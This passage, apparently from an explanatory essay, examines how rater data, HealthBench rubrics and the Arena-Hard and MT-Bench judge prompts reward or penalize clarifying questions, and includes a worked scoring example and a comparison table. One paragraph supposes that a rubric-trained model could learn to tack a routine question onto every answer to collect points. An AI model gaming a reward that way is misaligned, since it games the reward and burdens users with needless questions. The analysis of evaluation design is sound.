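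Unlike simple comparisons, an average of grades therefore reflects how much each group loses. Developers lose part of this advantage when they remove outliers. NVIDIA collected up to five ratings for a response and kept the three that agreed most closely. If three of five raters read the date the American way and two read it the British way, the three remaining grades are all 4 and no longer show that the date was ambiguous.

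HelpSteer3 (2025) collects comparisons on a seven-point scale, and each rater adds a short written reason. Unlike the score alone, these reasons could show whether a rater disliked a clarifying question because it was unnecessary or because they simply wanted an answer.

### Points for seeking context

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is more direct about missing details, because seeking context is one of its seven themes. It tests models on 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and every criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI judge decides which criteria the response meets. The score is

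score = points earned / maximum points available

where the maximum counts only the positive criteria.

An invented example shows how this scoring works for a vague request, "My head hurts, what should I take?" A rubric might award 8 points for listing warning signs that require urgent care, 7 for asking about other medicines and health conditions, and 5 for suggesting a common painkiller with suitable cautions. It might deduct 6 for assuming that the person has no other conditions. A response that meets the first three criteria without making that assumption earns all 20 points. One that lists the warning signs and suggests a painkiller with suitable cautions, but assumes that the person has no other conditions, earns 8 + 5 − 6 = 7, or 35%. A response that only asks about medicines and conditions also earns 7.

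The example rewards a response that both asks a question and helps. A physician decided in advance how much the question is worth in this particular case, with the medical stakes in mind. The judge only has to check whether the response asked about other medicines, and doesn't need to imagine the rest of the conversation. InstructGPT's raters had to decide for themselves how much a question was worth.

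When OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, its o3 model scored 60% overall and the older GPT-4o scored 32%. OpenAI said models still had considerable room to improve at seeking context for underspecified requests. Both models are now old, and a model's overall score can rise even if it asks for context no more often, since most of the points are given for other things.

A model trained on rubrics could learn to add a routine question to every answer, because the question earns points and the rubric may not penalize unnecessary ones. The physicians can prevent this only by including conversations that already have enough detail and rewarding direct answers to them.

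### One sentence in a judge's prompt

An AI judge's prompt takes the place of the rater's guideline. Arena-Hard, a benchmark that the research group LMSYS released in 2024, has an AI judge compare two answers to the same request. The judge is told that when a request has any ambiguity or more than one interpretation, "it is more helpful and appropriate to ask for clarifications or more information" than to answer based on assumptions.

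Arena-Hard's threshold for asking a clarifying question is even lower than LAION's, because its instruction has no exception for a reply that suits every reading. Taken literally, it means the judge should prefer the question about Rochester that OpenAI's Spec rejects. The judge should also prefer a clarifying question in reply to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which volunteers may answer under LAION's rule. A model trained to follow the Spec could therefore lose points for responding as its developer intended.

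The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but does not mention ambiguity. A one-line clarifying question can be relevant and accurate, but it has little depth or detail, so these criteria give a judge reasons to prefer a direct answer.

| Request | OpenAI's Spec, 2025 | Arena-Hard judge | MT-Bench judge |
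|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges in Rochester | Answer and invite a correction | Ask | Probably answer |
| The Giants' roster | Ask or cover all the teams | Ask | Probably answer |
| JavaScript translation, code only | Answer and note the assumption | Ask, if the missing environment counts as ambiguity | Probably answer |

The Arena-Hard sentence may have less effect than its wording suggests. The same prompt tells the judge to write its own answer before it looks at the two candidates. For the MasterChef Junior question, the judge must either ask a clarifying question or choose a series. If it writes down the American date, a response with the same date will look correct. The benchmark's creators also selected its prompts partly for specificity, so the judge sees few requests as vague as this one. The sentence would apply much more often if a developer used the prompt to judge ordinary conversations.
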